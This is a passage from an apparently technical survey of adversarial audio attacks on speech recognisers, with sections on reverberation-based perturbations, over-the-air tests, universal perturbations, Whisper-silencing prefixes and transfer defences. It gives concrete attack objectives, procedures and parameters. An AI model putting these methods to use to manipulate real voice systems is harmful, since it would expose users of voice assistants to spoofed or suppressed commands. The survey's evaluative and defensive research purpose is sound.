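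They also shift each copy by a random amount. Playback begins at an unpredictable moment, so the model's analysis windows will not line up with the audio as they did during the attack. Without the shifts, a perturbation could depend on one alignment.

Another simulated test, with the target "please open the door", compared newly generated room impulse responses with fixed pools, using either a different room for each response or many positions in one room.

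| Responses available to the attack | WER against the target | Exact target |
|---|---|---|
| New ones at every step | 10.7% | 86.2% |
| 128, from different rooms | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| 128, from one room | 48.6% | 47.8% |
| 32, from different rooms | 82.4% | 18.4% |
| 32, from one room | 87.2% | 14.0% |

A pool of 32 responses was too small, and quadrupling it roughly halved the error. However, the comparison may exaggerate the value of new responses, because the paper describes the fixed-pool version as choosing one response at each step, while the main version averages over eight. If that description is accurate, the gap in the table reflects the averaging as well as the variety of responses.

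Using one room or many made little difference. Ettenhofer and colleagues infer that the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone may matter more than the room's dimensions and reverberation time. An experiment on speaker recognition is consistent with this. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a universal perturbation on 100 pairs of positions in a single simulated room and tested it on 20 other pairs in the same room. It made the model identify the attacker's chosen speaker 90.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a perturbation of the same size computed without RIRs. The test does not show that the perturbation would work in another room. Also, making a model choose one of 109 speakers is easier than making it produce a whole sentence.

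### Simulation or measurement

An attacker can simulate as many varied responses as needed. Measured responses are more realistic but limited in number. The best evidence that measured responses help comes from Yakura and Sakuma, who combined three techniques: convolution with measured responses, added white noise, and a filter that kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. They played the resulting audio through a loudspeaker and removed each technique in turn.

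With the RIRs, the noise and the frequency limit combined, the attack could make DeepSpeech output "hello world" from two music clips at SNRs of 9.3 and 11.8 dB. Without the RIRs, it needed perturbations louder than the music, at SNRs of −4.2 and −3.8 dB. The RIRs cut the required amplitude to between a fifth and a sixth. Every combination that lacked either the noise or the frequency limit failed. The result covers only two clips and one short phrase.

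Ettenhofer and colleagues used only simulated responses, and their attacks lost nearly all their success in a real office. They suspected this was partly because simulated responses leave out the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. But *Imperio* reports attacks that were trained on simulated box-shaped rooms and worked in real ones. The three studies attacked different models, and none ran the same attack with both simulated and measured responses. An attacker, or an evaluator acting as one, has good reason to use both, because simulated rooms add variety and measured responses include the effects of the equipment.

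Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech-denoising models using a mix of simulated and recorded room impulse responses, then repeated the test with recorded responses alone. The attack succeeded against three of the four models in both tests. They assumed that the attacker knew the room's response, which makes the attack easier than it would be in an unknown room.

A radius can limit the perturbation either as it leaves the loudspeaker or as it reaches the listener. Qin and colleagues limit δ, while Schwarzer and colleagues limit r * δ, the version a listener in the room would hear. Limiting r * δ is more realistic, but it makes the projection step of PGD much harder. Pulling δ back inside a radius takes one calculation, whereas finding a δ whose reverberant version stays below the masking threshold requires partly inverting the room's effect on the sound.

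With the single floor reflection, the room's effect is easy to undo because no frequency loses more than half its amplitude. If the reflection were as strong as the direct sound, some frequencies would vanish, and no amplification could restore them. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore combined an approximate inverse filter with another round of gradient descent. They also had to relax their hearing limit from 12 to 6 dB below the usual threshold, and a slight crackling became audible.

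### Reverberation as the attack

In all these attacks, the perturbation is a sound added to the recording. *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the filter itself as the perturbation, so the model receives x * r′ instead of x + δ. The attacker starts with a measured RIR as r′ and changes it until the model outputs the target. A listener should hear speech in a slightly reverberant room.

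One filter for a whole recording gives too little control to produce a chosen sentence, so the attack uses many:

1. Align the recording with its transcript and cut it into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, joining any that are shorter than the filter.
2. Give each segment its own copy of a measured RIR, cut to a fraction of a second.
3. Convolve each segment with its filter, and overlap the results by a few milliseconds so that the joins do not click.
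4. Run the model, and adjust all the filters by gradient descent to lower the loss of the target sentence.

Two penalties keep the filters close to the measured response r. For K segments with filters r′ₖ and the resulting audio x′, the attack minimises

L(x′, t) + α · [(1/K) · Σ ‖r − r′ₖ‖₂ + ‖x * r − x′‖₂]

The first penalty compares the filters with the real response. The second compares the attacked audio with the same speech in natural reverberation. The weight α sets how much the attacker values natural-sounding audio over a successful attack.

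With white-box access to Wav2Vec2, the attack produced the target for 95% of 120 recordings. Measured against the original recordings, the SNR was below −4 dB, meaning the "noise" was stronger than the speech, but natural reverberation alone gave a similarly poor value. Measured against speech convolved with the unaltered RIR, the SNR was 18.7 dB. The adversarial part of the change therefore had about 12% of the amplitude of the reverberant speech, and nearly all the rest of the change was ordinary reverberation.

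An evaluator should report both numbers and say which recording served as the reference for each. The first number counts harmless reverberation as damage, while the second leaves out reverberation that the attacker chose to add and that someone who knew the original recording would notice.

The choice of reference may also matter for Parveez's poster, which uses the same reverberation attack. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against Wav2Vec2 and 100% of the time against a small English Whisper model, with SNRs of 15.5 and 18.7 dB. These SNRs are close to the value that Chen and colleagues measured against reverberant speech and far from their values against dry speech. Parveez does not name the reference. If it was the reverberant speech, these SNRs are not comparable with those of the additive attacks in the same poster.

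Chen and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to rate how likely each sound was to be an attack. For the reverberant attacks, the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) was 0.37. Guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.07 for additive attacks with an L∞ limit, 0.06 for those with an L2 limit and 0.28 for masked ones. These results are not directly comparable, because listeners had to tell the reverberant attacks from naturally reverberant speech, but the additive ones from clean recordings. The test supports the claim that the reverberant attack sounds like room reverberation, but it is only weak evidence that the attack is harder to notice than a masked perturbation.

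The attack also cannot exactly imitate a real room, because it applies a different filter to each phoneme, whereas a real room applies the same filter to all of them while the speaker and microphone stay still. The attack mostly alters the quiet tail of each filter and hardly changes the strong early reflections, which probably explains why listeners find the difference hard to hear.

Because a filter adds almost nothing to silence, it can also go undetected by tests designed for additive perturbations. Parveez tried a detector based on high-frequency energy in the pauses. It separated PGD attacks from clean recordings almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the reverberant attacks.

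Later work applies the idea to speaker models. *Malacopula* (2024) attacks speaker verification by optimising a small number of coefficients for a filter that an attacker can apply to speech of any length. Wang and colleagues use reverberation to protect a voice from cloning. They start with the most effective measured RIR of at most 30 milliseconds and optimise a change δ to its values, subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε. When they used reverberation without their other two techniques, a speaker-verification model rejected 84% to 95% of the cloned voices, depending on the cloning model, compared with 4% to 11% without protection.

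Here the radius limits changes to the filter instead of the audio. This suits reverberation better, but the radius is easy to misread because a small one can allow a large change in the audio. A filter of m values, each changed by at most ε, can change the amplitude at a given frequency by up to m · ε times its original value. At 16,000 samples per second, a 30-millisecond filter has 480 values, so a cap of 0.001 on each allows a change of 48% at the worst frequency, about as much as the floor reflection at half amplitude. Reports of a reverberant attack should therefore give the filter's length and scale along with the radius.

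## Attacks played through loudspeakers in real rooms

A perturbation played through a loudspeaker reverberates in the room before it reaches the microphone. The equipment also weakens some frequencies, other sounds mix in, and the attacker does not know exactly when the recording will start. An attacker can simulate all of these effects, but attacks have succeeded far less often in real rooms than in simulated ones.

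### Equipment, noise and timing

Attackers usually simulate the loudspeaker and microphone with a band-pass filter, which removes frequencies outside a chosen range. This stops the perturbation from relying on frequencies that the equipment cannot reproduce. Yakura and Sakuma kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, while Szurley and Kolter used a range of 100 to 7,500 Hz. Protopopov, in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), applied a filter of 50 to 8,000 Hz twice, once for each device. Audio at 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so at that rate Protopopov's filter removes only frequencies below 50 Hz. Real loudspeakers also boost and cut frequencies within their range, which none of these filters imitate.

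A filter also cannot represent clipping, the flattening of a sound's peaks when it exceeds the microphone's range. Clipping spoiled Szurley and Kolter's attack when they put the microphone close to a loud loudspeaker. The attack worked better once they moved the microphone away.

To simulate background noise, attackers add fresh white noise at each optimisation step. Yakura and Sakuma add it after the room's response, as if it arose at the microphone. They note that noise from the playback equipment should be added before the room's response, but they left it out to make the optimisation easier. Real background noise is rarely as uniform as white noise, and it can also help the attacker by hiding the perturbation. In simulations with recorded room responses, Schwarzer and colleagues seriously degraded the output of speech-denoising models when the background noise was no more than 30 dB below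 the speech.

An attack also has to work when the audio lines up differently with the model's frames. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, and sound travels about 2.1 cm between one sample and the next, so moving the microphone even slightly changes the alignment.

Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested this by putting less than 0.05 seconds of silence in front of files made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, rose from 0 to as much as 30. They fixed the problem by changing the alignment at every step:

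1. Draw a random whole number R from 1 to 320.
2. Put 320 − R samples of silence before the audio and R samples after it.
3. Compute the gradient, discard the part that belongs to the silence, and update the perturbation.

After 1,000 steps, the attack will have used, on average, about 306 of the 320 alignments, from 320 · (1 − (319/320)¹⁰⁰⁰). Three of the four files then produced the exact target transcription at every offset, and the fourth was off by at most one character.

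The files did much less well when played across 10 cm of air. Training with shifts lowered the average edit distance from 28.0 to 17.6 for a 29-character target, but only from 19.2 to 18.9 for a 22-character one. However, DeepSpeech also made 15 to 24 character errors on clean sentences of 28 to 60 characters played the same way. Some of the attack's failures therefore occurred because the model transcribed any played recording poorly, so a physical test needs clean speech as a control.

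### Four physical tests

The next four studies all assumed white-box access and tried to make the recognizer output a chosen sentence. They measure success differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Study | Model | Place and distance | Exact target | Evidence on audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szurley and Kolter, 2019 | DeepSpeech | Anechoic chamber, 15 cm in the best test | 3 of 4 playbacks in the best test | PESQ on digital files |
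| *Imperio*, 2019 | Kaldi | Laboratory and three other rooms, 1 to 6 m | 0 to 5 of 20 speech files | Segmental SNR of 3 to 12 dB for speech |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, 2023 | SpeechBrain encoder-decoder | Small office, 0.5 to 3 m | 0% of playbacks, or 8.4% after adapting to the room | Listeners called 2% to 6% of the room-trained files clean |
| Protopopov, 2026 | Wav2Vec2 | Room and distance not stated | 4 of 10 playbacks of one file | Still heard as noise |

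Szurley and Kolter tested their attacks in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs reflections, so the test covers the equipment but not room acoustics. In their best test, two loudspeakers 10 cm apart played the speech and the perturbation separately, and a language model corrected DeepSpeech's output. With a single loudspeaker and no language model, they report a word error rate of 3.0 and a character error rate of 2.25. These are probably error counts, since by their formula they would mean 300% and 225%. The abstract describes the attacks as robust in "multiple environments" and virtually imperceptible, but the paper gives playback results only for the chamber and PESQ scores only for digital attacks.

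The rooms in *Imperio* were more realistic. In the laboratory, the loudspeaker stood about 3 metres from the microphone, and the researchers could adjust the reverberation time. They made 20 files for each condition, left out any that clipped, and played the rest five times each. The WER below is again measured against the attacker's target. The filter length is how much of each room's response the attack simulated, assuming 16,000 samples per second.

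| Reverberation time | 32 ms filter: WER | 32 ms filter: exact | 512 ms filter: WER | 512 ms filter: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% | 1 of 20 | 42.0% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% | 0 of 20 | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |

The longer filter helped more at the two longer reverberation times than at the shortest, but it also made the perturbation louder, lowering the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. Adding a masking threshold to this attack raised the SNR to 5.5 dB. At the shortest reverberation time, the threshold also raised the WER from 33.3% to 69.6%, though two files still worked. The study includes no listening test, but perturbations at these levels are probably audible.

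The same method also produced exact successes in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, but only one or two in each. Neither reverberation time nor distance explains how the rooms ranked. The WER was 40.0% in the lecture room, which had the longest reverberation time, and 74.0% in the office, which had the shortest. The meeting room had the shortest distance, but its WER fell between the other two. One file worked even with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

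It is unclear whether an attacker benefits from knowing the room. In *Imperio*, perturbations trained on a wide range of rooms had a lower WER for speech than those adapted to the laboratory (42.2% against 65.0%). But across speech, music and birdsong, each approach produced six exact successes from 60 files, so neither did better on this stricter measure.

Ettenhofer and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks worked better with a narrower range of simulated reverberation times. When they narrowed the range from 0.2–0.8 seconds to 0.4–0.5 seconds, the word error rate measured against the target phrase "please open the door" fell from 95.0% to 74.8%, and the share of playbacks transcribed exactly as the target rose from zero to 8.4%. They chose the narrower range by playing attacks in the same office, so it was partly tuned to the test. Two of the 50 recordings worked in all ten playbacks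 and account for nearly half of the successes.

### The 2026 test on Wav2Vec2

Protopopov used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, whereas Qin and colleagues had used one and Ettenhofer and colleagues eight. Each room was a box with a smaller box inside to represent a sofa and cloth on one wall to represent a curtain. The attack's loss is the sum of the CTC losses from all the rooms plus a masking penalty multiplied by λ. The attack starts with λ at zero and raises it each time Wav2Vec2 outputs the target in every room.

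For each version of the attack, Protopopov played one file ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop's built-in microphone.

| Simulation used | λ | Exact target | WER against the target | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 of 10 | 44% | 1.0 hours |
| Everything | 0.15 | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| No equipment filter | 0 | 0 of 10 | 45% | 1.4 hours |
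| No equipment filter | 0.15 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| No rooms | 0 | 0 of 10 | 86% | 0.3 hours |
| No rooms | 0.15 | 0 of 10 | 87% | 1.1 hours |
| No time shifts | 0 | 0 of 10 | 83% | 0.5 hours |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 1 of 10 | 24% | 5.0 hours |

Simulating rooms made the largest difference. Without it, most of the words were wrong even when the attack included the equipment filter, the time shifts and the masking penalty.

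Protopopov expected masking to weaken the attack but concluded that it made the attack more effective. The table does not establish this, because the masked attacks also ran for much longer. With the full simulation, 10,000 steps took just over two days, so 1.0 hours is about 200 steps and 11.5 hours about 2,400. The extra steps could have made the target more probable in every simulated room, leaving a margin for effects that the simulation missed. Separating the two explanations would require running the attack for the same number of steps with λ at zero and playing the result.

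Other studies give little support to the masking explanation. In *Imperio*, which limited both versions to 2,000 steps, masking made the attack worse. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that masking lowered the average WER from 36.5% to 26.4% in simulated rooms but raised it from 94.8% to 97.4% in the real office. Their masked perturbations also had about four times the amplitude of the unmasked ones, which could explain the lower WER in simulation. Longer optimisation is therefore the more likely reason for Protopopov's result.

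The perturbation became less noticeable as λ rose, but people still heard it as noise. The number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially with λ, and Protopopov stopped before reaching a value at which the attack might have become imperceptible.

### What ten playbacks can show

Four successes in ten playbacks gives a very imprecise estimate of the success rate. If the playbacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 12% to 74%, and for no successes in ten it would be 0% to 31%. The difference between four successes and two is therefore no evidence that the equipment filter helped, and the difference between four and none is weak evidence on its own. The WERs of 9% and 87% are much stronger evidence for simulating rooms.

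Playing one file repeatedly also measures only how consistently that file works in one place, not whether the method works for other recordings, sentences, loudspeakers or rooms. Each row of the table comes from a single file, so some of the differences between rows could be due to the choice of file.

An evaluator with time for 100 playbacks would usually learn more from playing 50 files twice than from playing ten files ten times. The equipment should vary too. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of speaker recognition, combines three loudspeakers, priced from about $50 to $300, with three recording devices. But all its recordings were made in one soundproof studio at a distance of 0.3 metres, so the dataset covers variation between devices much better than variation between rooms.

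### The gap between simulation and reality

Two of the four studies allow a direct comparison between simulated and physical success. Ettenhofer and colleagues' attack produced "please open the door" exactly in 86.2% of simulated trials but never in the office at 0.5 metres, and its WER rose from 10.7% in simulation to 95.0% in the office. Averaged over four target sentences, the WER rose from 94.8% at 0.5 metres to 99.0% at 3 metres, so the attack failed almost completely.

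Protopopov's files presumably worked in all of the simulated rooms, because the attack raised λ only after that happened. Without masking, a file that succeeded in more than 700 simulated rooms failed in all ten real playbacks. With masking and the longer run, it succeeded in four of the ten. The simulated figure is not a fair test, since the attack had optimised the file for those same rooms, but it shows that adding rooms from one simulator is not enough by itself to close the gap between simulated and real playback.

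Ettenhofer and colleagues suspected that the gap between simulated and physical success came from the loudspeaker and microphone, which their simulation left out. Protopopov included a simple filter to simulate the equipment and still found a large gap, but the filter was too crude to rule out the equipment as the cause. Neither paper reports how well the model transcribed clean speech in the same setup, so poor recordings may explain part of the gap. An evaluator can use simulation to choose which attacks to play, but should not report simulated success as an estimate of physical success.

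### Attacks that are both inaudible and reliable

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown that a perturbation played in an ordinary room can reliably make a speech recognizer output a chosen sentence while remaining inaudible. Some attacks have been reliable under narrow conditions, and others have been hard to hear as digital files.

Yakura and Sakuma achieved the highest success rate for chosen phrases. They hid three short phrases in each of two music clips and played the files in a meeting room, half a metre from the microphone. DeepSpeech output the phrase in all ten playbacks of every file, at SNRs of 0.2 to 13.4 dB. None of the 25 listeners for each file could identify the phrase without a list of options, but 32% to 56% heard something abnormal.

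They found these files by playing 500 candidates ten times each for every combination of clip and phrase, which took more than 18 hours per combination. A candidate that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the best of several hundred candidates may owe their perfect scores partly to luck. The files would therefore probably be less reliable in a new test, particularly in another room. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports 100% over-the-air success without access to the target model, but Protopopov does not consider that attack truly imperceptible.

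Untargeted attacks have come closer to working in real rooms. *Whispering Under the Eaves* tested a privacy tool by playing ten recordings altered by the tool from a laptop to phones running voice assistants. It counted a recording as protected if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong in the best of three playbacks. On Apple's Siri, the tool protected all ten recordings at 10 and 20 cm and eight at 50 cm. On Google Assistant, it protected ten at 10 cm but only five at 50 cm, and on Amazon's Alexa it never protected more than five. The altered speech was plainly degraded, and listeners rated it 2.9 out of 5 on average.

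*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) reports the strongest recent result. Its main attack changes features computed from the speech, then generates a new recording from them with a vocoder, a neural network that turns features into sound. The researchers played 100 utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 78.2% for the attacked speech and 7.5% for clean speech played the same way, so playback alone does not explain the errors.

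Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings indistinguishable. They apparently listened to the digital files, so the test does not show whether someone in the room would have noticed the attack. The physical test also lacked a control condition using speech passed through the vocoder without an attack, although such speech had a WER of only 6.6% as a digital file. The paper does not name the target model or give the distance, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. The experiment is good evidence that an untargeted attack can survive playback in one indoor setup and may be hard to notice, but it did not test other rooms or devices.

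## Perturbations reused on other recordings and other models

An attacker can save time by using one perturbation on many recordings instead of computing a separate one for each. Computing the perturbation on a different model also removes the need for white-box access to the target model. Both kinds of reuse usually weaken the attack, because the perturbation is no longer tailored to the particular recording or model being attacked.

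### One perturbation for many recordings

A universal perturbation has to work on speech that the attacker has not heard. The attacker collects training recordings and looks for the single δ that makes the average loss as large as possible:

maximise E over recordings (x, y) of L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This has the same form as an attack that averages over rooms, except that the recording changes at each step instead of the room.

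Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, aimed for a minimum success rate instead of a high average loss. If C(x) is the model's transcript of x, they wanted a perturbation with

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and P(CER of C(x + δ) against C(x) > 0.5) ≥ p

The attack succeeds on a recording when the number of character edits is more than half the length of the model's own clean transcript. Their procedure builds δ up gradually:

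1. Start from δ = 0 and take a training recording x.
2. Transcribe x + δ. If the attack already succeeds, go on to the next recording.
3. Otherwise, look for a small addition r that spoils this recording too, by minimising c · ‖r‖₂² − L(x + δ + r, C(x)) with signed gradient steps.
4. Add r to δ and clip every sample to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Keep going through the training set until δ succeeds on a share p of separate validation recordings.

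They attacked DeepSpeech with 5,000 training recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The perturbation lasted about nine seconds, and they cut it to fit shorter recordings.

| Cap ε (16-bit scale) | Peak of δ relative to the speech | Success on unseen recordings | Average CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 64% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 82% |
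| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 95% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 111% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 107% |

These decibel figures are ratios of peak amplitudes, like Carlini and Wagner's. If the speech peaks at ten times its RMS amplitude, a ratio of 32 dB guarantees only that the SNR is at least 12 dB.

Random noise with the same cap did far less damage, so loudness alone doesn't explain the result. The paper is less clear about how many recordings an attacker needs. It reports a success rate of 80.47% after training on 1,000 recordings and the same rate in its main results for 5,000, so either the other 4,000 recordings added nothing or one of the figures is a mistake.

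Olivier and Raj made a universal version of their language-confusion attack on Whisper. They trained one perturbation on 70 sentences, and at about 40 dB it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

### Perturbing live speech

An attacker can add a universal perturbation to live speech, but the perturbation is the same whatever the speaker says. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt the perturbation to the speaker without waiting for the end of the sentence. They trained a small neural network, called a generator, that produces a new three-second perturbation in a few milliseconds.

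The system transcribes one to four seconds of speech, and a language model then predicts up to 15 tokens of what the speaker will say next. The generator uses both the sound and the text. The target was a Wav2Vec2 model with a WER of 2% on LibriSpeech. The SNR was 20 dB within the three perturbed seconds, and the rest of each recording was clean.

The main result, a WER of 35.6%, is for a perturbation that starts the moment the system stops listening. But the system needed between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds before it could start the perturbation, nearly all of it for the language model. Xie and colleagues tested delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second, so only the results for 1 second describe an attack that their hardware could carry out. At that delay, the WER averaged 17.0% over the four listening times, compared with 14.2% for the same generator without any text and 12.2% for a universal perturbation.

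They also ran PGD on the same three seconds, with access to the whole recording and its correct transcript, and it reached only 17.0%, compared with 35.6% for the generator. A weak PGD attack, run for 40 steps, is a more likely explanation than theirs, which is that the predicted text makes up for the generator's lack of access to the rest of the recording. The generator's perturbation was within the radius that PGD was searching, so a well-tuned PGD attack should have found something at least as harmful. The generator also did worse, at 23.5%, when they replaced the predicted words with the target model's transcript of the actual ones.

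### Prefixes that silence Whisper

Whisper's decoder keeps producing tokens until it outputs a marker for the end of the text. If that marker comes first, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a short sound that has this effect when an attacker places it in front of almost any speech. They looked for the prefix a that maximises

Σ over training recordings x of log P(first token is the end marker | a followed by x)

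The prefix lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and no sample may exceed 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1. The attack leaves the speech itself unchanged but can still work because each vector Whisper's encoder produces depends on the whole 30-second window, including the prefix.

Raina and colleagues trained one prefix for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on unseen LibriSpeech recordings. The share of recordings with an empty transcript ranged from 97.8% for the multilingual medium model to 99.7% for tiny.en. Transcripts averaged about 18 words without the attack and less than one word with it. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

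The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the transcripts of those failures averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the recordings it silenced. Even when it failed, the prefix shortened the transcripts to 25 words on average. The same prefixes often worked on other speech datasets, and also when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing. These results apply only to the window that contains the prefix, so in a recording longer than 30 seconds, the attacker would presumably have to insert the sound again.

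The limit of 0.02 is not comparable with the radius of an added perturbation. If every sample of the prefix is at the limit, its L2 norm is 0.02 × √10,240, or about 2.0. For the earlier ten-second recording with a norm of 20, that gives an SNR of 20 dB. However, an added perturbation at 20 dB is spread over ten seconds of speech that partly masks it, whereas the prefix plays alone, only 8 dB below the average level of the speech. Subtracting the original file from the attacked one doesn't measure the prefix's size either, because the prefix delays all the speech by 0.64 seconds, which would make the difference very large.

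An evaluator should report a prefix's length, amplitude and level relative to the speech. Raina and colleagues argue that their prefix is imperceptible because it is short and quieter than speech, but they also expect it to sound like static. Most listeners would probably hear half a second of static before someone speaks, though they might not find it suspicious.

### Quieter prefixes and a filter

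Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how quiet an attacker could make the prefix on two small models, tiny.en and small.en. At an amplitude of 0.005, a quarter of the original, it still silenced all the test recordings on tiny.en and 98% on small.en. At 0.0025, it silenced 74% on tiny.en and 9% on small.en. When they moved the sound from the start of the recording to half a second in, its success rate fell below 10% on both models.

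They then relaxed the goal to what they call partial suppression, which rewards the end marker anywhere within the first few tokens, so Whisper may output a word or two before it stops. The benefit was clearest when they shortened the prefix to 0.3 seconds at an amplitude of 0.005. On tiny.en, the relaxed attack produced empty transcripts for 88% of recordings, compared with 38% for the original goal.

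Their claim that partial suppression also allows a quieter prefix is doubtful. It depends on a WER of 97% at an amplitude of 0.00125, compared with 37.5% for a random prefix. But only 9% of the transcripts were empty, and the average transcript was still 90% of its usual length. If the attack had silenced 9% of the recordings and left the rest alone, the WER would have been about 43%. BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text, also fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.56. Training for partial suppression did not converge on the larger model, small.en, so there is no reliable result for it.

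Wong and Shen also tried a simple defence, a low-pass filter that removes high frequencies before the audio reaches Whisper. They tested it on tiny.en against a prefix trained to suppress the whole transcript. With a cut-off at 6.5 or 7 kHz, the share of empty transcripts fell from 100% to 35–37%. Roughly a third to a half of the attack's effect remained, depending on the measure. The filter hardly affected transcription of audio without the prefix.

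Oddly, though, a cut-off of 5 kHz removed more of the prefix but left 55% of transcripts empty. Most of the tests ran only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between cut-offs. The attacker also did not know about the filter. An attacker who did could include it in the optimisation in the same way as room reverberation, since both are convolutions.

The prefixes didn't work on another size of Whisper. In one test, the prefix for small.en silenced 95% of recordings on small.en and none on tiny.en. The prefix for tiny.en silenced 80% on tiny.en and none on small.en.

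### Why a perturbation can work on another model

When a perturbation computed on a surrogate also works on another model, researchers call this transfer. The linear approximation behind FGSM shows what transfer depends on. Let s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and g the gradient of the target's. The attacker can compute only s and chooses δ = ε · sign(s), so the target's loss changes by about

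ε · Σ gᵢ · sign(sᵢ)

The perturbation raises the target's loss at each sample where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If all samples are equally sensitive and the signs agree on a share q of them, the attack has 2q − 1 times the effect of a direct attack. It has half the effect when the signs agree on three quarters of the samples, and does no better than random noise when they agree on half.

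Neekhara and colleagues computed universal perturbations on DeepSpeech and tested them on a recogniser with a different architecture, based on WaveNet. At a cap of 200, success fell from 80.5% on DeepSpeech to 31.2% on the WaveNet model. At a cap of 400, it fell less, from 88.2% to 63.3%. They do not report testing random noise on the WaveNet model, so it is unclear how much of that 63.3% any noise of the same loudness would have caused.

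### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

A company that fine-tunes a public model trains the public weights further on its own recordings. If this changes the weights only a little, the gradients of the public and fine-tuned models should agree on most samples, and perturbations should transfer well.

Experiments by Nafez and colleagues support this. They fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech in each of three languages: Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed the perturbations only on the public models, at 27 dB, using 50 steps of their version of PGD. The table gives averages over the three languages. Its last two columns are for models trained with defences, which the next part explains.

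| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | Ordinary fine-tuning, attacked | Standard adversarial fine-tuning, attacked | TransferBreaker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6% | 93.4% | 48.4% | 27.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7% | 83.4% | 43.4% | 26.0% |
| XLSR | 18.3% | 100.4% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS-1B | 15.9% | 93.1% | 38.0% | 26.4% |
| Average WER | 16.4% | 92.6% | 42.8% | 27.8% |

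Ordinary noise does not explain these errors. Nafez and colleagues also added babble, a recording of many voices at once, to the Polish test speech at 15 dB. The babble had four times the amplitude of a perturbation at 27 dB, but it raised the WER of three ordinarily fine-tuned models by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

More fine-tuning data gave little protection. Whisper medium and XLSR were fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and tested along the way. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the WER under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%. A company that fine-tunes on a large private dataset therefore gets a more accurate model, but one that remains almost as easy to attack through the public model it started from.

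### Training against transferred attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning adds perturbed recordings, with their correct transcripts, to the training data. The standard version looks for the model weights w that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the radius:

minimise over w: E over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)]

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Nafez and colleagues approximate it with ten steps of PGD on the current version of the model. They train at 22 dB and test at 27 dB. The perturbations are therefore larger in training, which is meant to compensate for the short attack.

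Standard adversarial fine-tuning reduced the average WER under transferred attacks from 92.6% to 42.8%. It is meant to protect the model from every perturbation within the radius, including many that an attacker with only the public model would never find. Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker, which has three parts, to focus on the perturbations that such an attacker would use.

The first part of the method computes perturbations as the attacker would, on the frozen public model instead of the model in training. The second part uses gradients from both models. Early PGD steps mostly follow the public model's gradient, and by the last step the two gradients have equal weight, so the perturbation tends to harm both models. For each training example, the method chooses at random between the two kinds of perturbation.

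The third part is a penalty on the encoder's output. Let h be the encoder output of the model in training, h₀ the encoder output of the public model, and d the number of values in each. With the default weights, the total loss is

L(x, y) + 4 · L(x + δ, y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖₂² / d

The last term pulls the representation of the attacked speech towards the public model's representation of the clean speech, so the later layers pass less of the perturbation's effect on to the transcript.

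TransferBreaker lowered the average WER under transferred attacks to 27.8%. On clean speech, its average WER was 18.9%, better than the 20.3% for standard adversarial fine-tuning but worse than the 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training Whisper medium for one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours with TransferBreaker, compared with 2.9 hours for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 0.4 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

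### An attacker who knows the defence

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who uses the public model unchanged. An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can fine-tune the same public model with the same method and compute perturbations on the result. Nafez and colleagues tested this adaptive attack using surrogates trained on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, against target models trained on Common Voice. The attacker still had no access to the target or its training data.

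Under this attack, three of the models had WERs between 37% and 49% on Polish and Portuguese. For two of those models, the table shows how the WER depends on what the attacker has access to.

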